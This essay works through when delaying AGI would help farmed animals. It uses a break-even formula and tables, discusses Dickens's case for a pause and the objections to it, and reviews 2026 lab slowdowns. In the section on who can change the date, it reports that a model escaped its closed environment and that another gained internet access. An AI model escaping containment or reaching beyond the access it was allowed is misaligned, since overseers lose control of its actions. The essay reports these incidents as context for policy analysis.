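
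(1 − p) × S × H

Now suppose that people delay AGI by d years, and that the chance of AGI ending farming becomes p′. Animals then suffer for the d years of the delay whatever happens, and for the other H − d years only if AGI fails to end farming:

S × d + (1 − p′) × S × (H − d)

The delay helps if it makes the expected suffering smaller, which simplifies to

p′ × (H − d) > p × H

So p must rise by more than p × d ÷ (H − d). If p is 50% and the delay, d, is five years, p must rise by more than 2.6 percentage points when H is 100 years, and by more than 16.7 points when H is 20 years. The table gives the rise needed, in percentage points, in other cases.

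| p without delay | Length of delay | H = 20 years | H = 50 years | H = 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 5 years | 10.7 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1 year | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5 years | 16.7 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 10 years | Impossible | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 5 years | Impossible | 8.9 | 4.2 |

"Impossible" means that p would have to exceed 100%. If AGI is already very likely to end farming, or farming would end soon anyway, no improvement in the odds can make up for the wait.

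S cancels out of the result because it multiplies every term. Two people who agree on p, p′ and H should therefore agree on whether a delay helps farmed animals, even if one thinks meat chickens suffer 830 million DALYs a year and the other thinks they suffer 6.4 million. The scale of factory farming makes the decision more important without favouring hurry or delay.

The result depends heavily on H, which nobody knows. Taylor says his implicit goal as an advocate used to be to help end factory farming by 2100. If farming lasted until then without AGI's help, and AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030, H would be 70 and a five-year delay would have to raise p from 50% by 3.8 points to break even. But 2100 was a goal, not a forecast. Someone unsure about H should use its average. For example, a 90% chance of 20 years and a 10% chance of 1,000 years average 118 years, which lowers the threshold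 to 2.2 points. If farming might spread through space for millions of years, the threshold is practically zero, and all that matters is whether delay raises or lowers p.

The calculation assumes that S is constant. If suffering grew by 1.85% annually, the recent growth rate of land animal slaughter, the 2.6-point threshold would fall to 0.9, because the later years of suffering that AGI might prevent would be worse than the years of the delay. If suffering shrank by 1.85% annually, the threshold would rise to 5.9, so steady progress on welfare would weaken the case for delay.

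AGI might also make farming harsher. Subtracting the expected worsening from p accounts for this. If AGI has a 50% chance of ending farming and a 25% chance of doubling its suffering, the net figure is 25%, and it has to rise by only 1.3 percentage points to justify a five-year delay when H is 100. With a 40% chance of ending farming and a 30% chance of tripling its suffering, the net figure is negative, so delay helps even if the odds never improve.

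By the same reasoning, if p starts at 50% and rises by one percentage point a year, the best wait is 25 years when H is 100 and zero when H is 50 or less.

### When the size of the toll matters again

Delay also affects people, and S doesn't cancel once their losses count too. Let q be the chance that AGI kills everyone, q′ that chance after a delay, V the harm of everyone dying, and C what people lose in each year without AGI. Delay is then worthwhile if

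S × [p′(H − d) − pH] + V × (q − q′) > C × d

Everything must be in the same unit, such as DALYs, and p now includes cases in which farming ends because everyone is dead.

Dickens guesses that misaligned AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone. If AGI otherwise has a 50% chance of ending farming, the total chance that farming ends is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. If a five-year delay halves the risk of extinction and changes nothing else, the total falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. With H at 100, the expected number of years without farms drops from 70 to 57. For farmed animals alone, the delay is a mistake, because it makes people more likely to survive and they may keep farming.

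But the delay also lowers the chance that everyone dies by 20 percentage points. Leaving C aside, the delay is worthwhile if 0.2 × V is more than 13 × S, which means V must be more than 65 × S. If eight billion people die with an average of 40 years left, V is 320 billion years of life. If only meat chickens count, 65 × S is 54 billion DALYs, and the delay is clearly worthwhile. If pigs, fish and shrimp count at their median welfare ranges, 65 × S is between 390 and 520 billion, and the delay fails the test unless the calculation also includes future generations, longer human lives or wild animals. The answer could therefore depend on whether shrimp can suffer.

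Whether a delay does more good than harm can also depend on the benefits people miss while they wait. Suppose there is no risk of extinction, H is 100, and a five-year delay raises p from 50% to 60%. The delay then adds seven expected years without farms, which would avert about 6 billion DALYs for chickens alone, or 42 to 56 billion with the other animals. If AGI would give 60 more years to each of the 62 million people who die annually, people lose about 19 billion years of life to the delay, so it is a net gain only if the other animals count too. With the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's model, people would lose over 430 billion years, and the delay would be a net loss even with the other animals included.

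A commenter under *“AI pause” talk [...] dooms [...] to more of the same* applies a similar test to human survival. If the risk without a pause is low and a pause barely reduces it, pausing makes things worse. If the risk is high and would be much lower after 20 years, pausing improves the odds even for people who are young now.

### Would delay make AGI more likely to end farming?

The most hopeful reason to think delay would help animals is that it would give researchers longer to work on alignment. Dickens gives an aligned AI a 50% chance of being good for animals if today's techniques work, and 80% if researchers have time to find a deeper solution. If we treat those figures as chances of ending farming, a five-year delay would help animals on balance if it had more than a 9% chance of raising the figure from 50% to 80% when H is 100, or more than a 56% chance when H is 20.

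More time could also help people decide what to teach an AI about animals. According to *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, even those who want developers to fix only broad values and leave other decisions to the AI don't yet know where to draw the line. Current training methods also compress and distort what developers try to teach, so the AI may not draw the line where they intended.

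A year of delay may not add much research, though. James Faville, commenting on one of Dickens's essays, points out that even if AGI is close, automated researchers could do a lot of thinking in a short time. If so, people might learn more in a few months with advanced AI than in several years without it. This favours delaying the last steps, when such tools exist, over delaying everything now.

Alternative proteins would benefit too if companies used the extra years to win approvals, build factories and get people used to the food. Hayley Clatterbuck agrees that building capacity isn't a significant bottleneck in itself, but thinks that social and legal barriers could discourage the investment that would make the alternatives competitive. A delay would help if advocates used it to remove those barriers. But this progress could also end farming sooner without AGI, which would shorten H. A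 five-point rise from 50% justifies a five-year delay if H is 100, but not if H is 50.

Waiting could also make things worse. Meat consumption is rising, and as factory farming spreads to more countries, more people will depend on it for work and more companies will lobby for it. Bans on cultivated meat could spread too, so an AGI that arrived in ten years might face more opposition than one that arrived tomorrow. But some American bans are temporary, so the trend could reverse.

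There is no good estimate of how these influences combine. A delay in which people did nothing for animals would probably leave p about the same, so farmed animals would lose those years for little gain. A delay that produced better alignment methods could easily pass the test when H is 100, but might well fail it when H is 20.

### Dickens's case for a pause

Dickens ranks campaigning for a pause first among ways to help animals in a world with advanced AI, though he holds this ranking weakly. He thinks people probably won't have time to work out how to make AI good for animals on the current schedule. He also expects slower approaches to alignment to be better for animals.

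*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues more broadly that even after researchers learn to align a superintelligence, people will face many other dangers, including misuse, the mistreatment of animals or digital minds, and the seizure of power by a small group. Any one of these could ruin the future, so solving one achieves little if the rest remain. A global moratorium would give people longer to work on all of them.

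As a hypothetical example, if five such problems each had an independent 70% chance of being solved, the chance of solving all five would be 17%. Solving one for certain would raise that to 24%. Extra time that raised each problem's chance to 80% would bring the chance of solving all five to 33%.

Dickens doesn't think people can leave these problems to the superintelligence. If its values are fixed, they have to be right from the start. If it lets its operators change its goals, the first people to control it could use it to take over the world. A commenter suggests a middle way, in which the AI refuses to help with power grabs but accepts changes that many parties approve through a legitimate process. Dickens replies that nobody knows how to build that, and that a small error in any fixed value could be permanent. The commenter favours a pause or a major slowdown anyway.

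Another commenter argues that once alignment is solved, the remaining problem is a political struggle over whose values the AI adopts. If people who cared about animals won, the AI would care about animals too. Dickens accepts this but expects power-hungry people to win.

He has doubts about his own proposal. A pause would be hard to achieve, and he is only guessing that a later superintelligence would be more likely to consider animals. He isn't confident that campaigning for a pause is the best thing to do, but "nothing else looks clearly better".

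His case also has little to do with farms. He expects transformative AI to end factory farming, so p in the break-even formula is already high. If it is above 95% and H is 100, no five-year delay can help farmed animals. His reasons for a pause must therefore rest on AI's possible effects on people, wild animals and digital minds, and on his view that the future will probably be good for sentient beings if humanity survives. An advocate who cares mainly about chickens can't simply adopt his conclusion.

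### Objections to pausing

Many people think a pause is unachievable because governments see AI as a strategic technology and each fears that others will cheat. Supporters of a pause point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries have followed without a world government. Opponents reply that the strongest countries already had nuclear weapons and kept them.

Opponents also fear a pause would do harm even if governments agreed to one. Researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models, so alignment might progress more slowly. Developers could catch up quickly afterwards, leaving less time to adjust to each advance. Research might move into secret projects or countries with looser rules. One opponent estimates a 30 to 40% chance that a successfully enforced global pause would lead to tyranny, and a 1 to 2% chance of catastrophe from failed alignment. These are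 personal guesses, and the one for catastrophe is far below Dickens's 40%.

If a campaign for a pause can backfire, its chance of success matters. Suppose that success means a five-year delay that raises p from 50% to 60%, while failure means no delay and a fall in p to 45%, because the most careful developers have lost their lead. With H at 100, success gains seven expected years without farms and failure loses five, so the campaign needs at least a 42% chance of success. With H at 20, the campaign harms farmed animals even if it succeeds. If failure changes nothing, however, even a small chance of success gives farmed animals an expected benefit when H is 100. These numbers are invented, but they show why advocates should consider what would happen if a campaign failed.

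A pause could also slow research that could help animals. One commenter on Dickens's essay thinks pausing AI would probably mean pausing or reversing technical progress in general. That seems too pessimistic, since governments could restrict the largest general models and still allow software that designs growth media or proteins. Animal advocates who support a pause have good reason to ask for an exemption for such software.

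### Who can change the date?

AI developers have the most direct control, and in 2026 some of them used it. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that a badly implemented version could make things worse. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment.

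The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) identifies competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

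The latest announcements came on 30 November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security.

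If AGI arrived six weeks later as a result, the delay would have to raise p from 50% by only 0.06 percentage points when H is 100, or 0.3 when H is 20. But AGI may not arrive any later, because competitors can carry on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to bind every company. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. At each checkpoint, a model would have to be shown to be safe before going further.

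Amodei wants to use the extra time to improve operations, alignment, and testing, and to understand what happens inside models. None of these priorities directly concerns animals. Such a slowdown might still help animals by improving alignment, but advocates and the few researchers who study animals' place in AI values would have to do any work on that question.

Animal groups can't set the date of AGI, but they can join campaigns to influence governments. One volunteer who commented on Dickens's essay said that more than 50 people were lobbying Congress on the same day for a ban on superintelligence, and that his own representative quietly supported one. This is encouraging for campaigners but is weak evidence about whether a law would pass.

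### What should advocates do while they are unsure?

Advocates can try to raise p without changing when AGI arrives. If H is 100, raising p from 50% to 51% spares farmed animals as much suffering as bringing AGI forward by two years. If H is 20, the same increase is equivalent to about five months. Work on p is useful only if someone knows how to raise it.

*A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (Lizka and West, 2025) divides the future into a fairly normal period and a transformed one, and argues that most of what advocates can do now will have no predictable effect on the transformed one. Unless there is a specific reason to expect an effect to last, Lizka and West would count it as roughly zero. They mostly think about AI, not animals, and spent only about three days on the review, which Anima International commissioned.

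They don't accept that an enormous number of future animals makes up for this. A speculative project could just as easily do harm, so multiplying its uncertain effect by a huge number doesn't make it worth funding. For example, advocates might persuade developers to give an AI detailed beliefs about how to treat hens, and those beliefs might lead the AI to keep some version of farming going when it would otherwise have disappeared.

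They also recommend discounting ordinary reforms, because companies may not honour today's pledges in a transformed economy. An estimate for Anima International's work in Poland was based on pledges staying relevant for a median of 37 years, while their rough alternative is nine. With the 10% annual discount they suggest as a simple model, a reform that would otherwise have helped hens for 37 years is worth as much as one certain to last just under ten. They consider it reasonable, if crude, to ignore any benefit more than ten years away.

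Bollard objected that pledges could outlast great changes. In a comment, he described six possible worlds in 2050, including three where people still eat at McDonald's and its cage-free egg pledge still matters. He didn't think those three were obviously less likely than the others. Ben West replied that companies already feel justified in dropping such pledges when egg prices rise 40%, and that an upheaval of the world order would give them an even better excuse. He also suspected that if McDonald's ran without human workers, someone would soon find something more profitable than cages.

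Bollard's scenarios are a good reason to give some weight to what happens after AGI, but West is right that a pledge needs someone to enforce it. Delaying AGI would give existing pledges more time to work, whether Bollard or West is right about what follows.

Lizka and West are more hopeful about preventing bad decisions from becoming permanent. They point out that the US Department of Agriculture has instructions to buy surplus farm products. If AI systems enforced such laws after people had stopped wanting meat, farms could continue even with no customers. They hadn't found a concrete project ready for large amounts of money, but thought researchers should look for one.

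*Animals in AI transformed futures* reviews a similar list of projects, including campaigns for a pause, and finds none of them strongly compelling. It says pause groups are easy to join because they already want volunteers, but that advocates should look at how well past public campaigns have worked. It also warns that misguided projects could do irreversible damage to such a new field.

Other writers think advocates should change their plans more. Taylor suggests that advocates who see a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years should aim to align advanced AI, and the people who control it, with animals' interests by 2030, while continuing some work that would be useful if AGI came much later. Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, recommends that advocates divide their efforts as a group. Some would do slow work, such as moral philosophy and traditional campaigns,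 in case AGI is far away. Others would work on AI values in case alignment is going well, or on a pause and regulation in case it isn't. He thinks individuals should usually specialise because expertise takes years to build.

*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* makes the strongest case for continuing ordinary animal advocacy. It compares AI to nuclear power, which still supplies only about 9% of the world's electricity after some 70 years. It predicts that accidents or terrorism involving AI will kill dozens or hundreds of people, and that Western governments will then severely restrict AI. In that case AGI might be decades away, and farmed animals would depend on advocates until then.

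He would give the same advice even if he were sure that by 2035 either everyone would be dead or cultivated meat would be free, because animals would still suffer on farms until then. The argument doesn't require estimating p, p′ or H, though it favours reforms that take effect quickly. West thinks the essay underestimates how much AI could change, but he agrees that plans for a slower future can still be the better choice, because projects that assume AGI is close are often more speculative. He encourages advocates to check whether their own work could produce results sooner.
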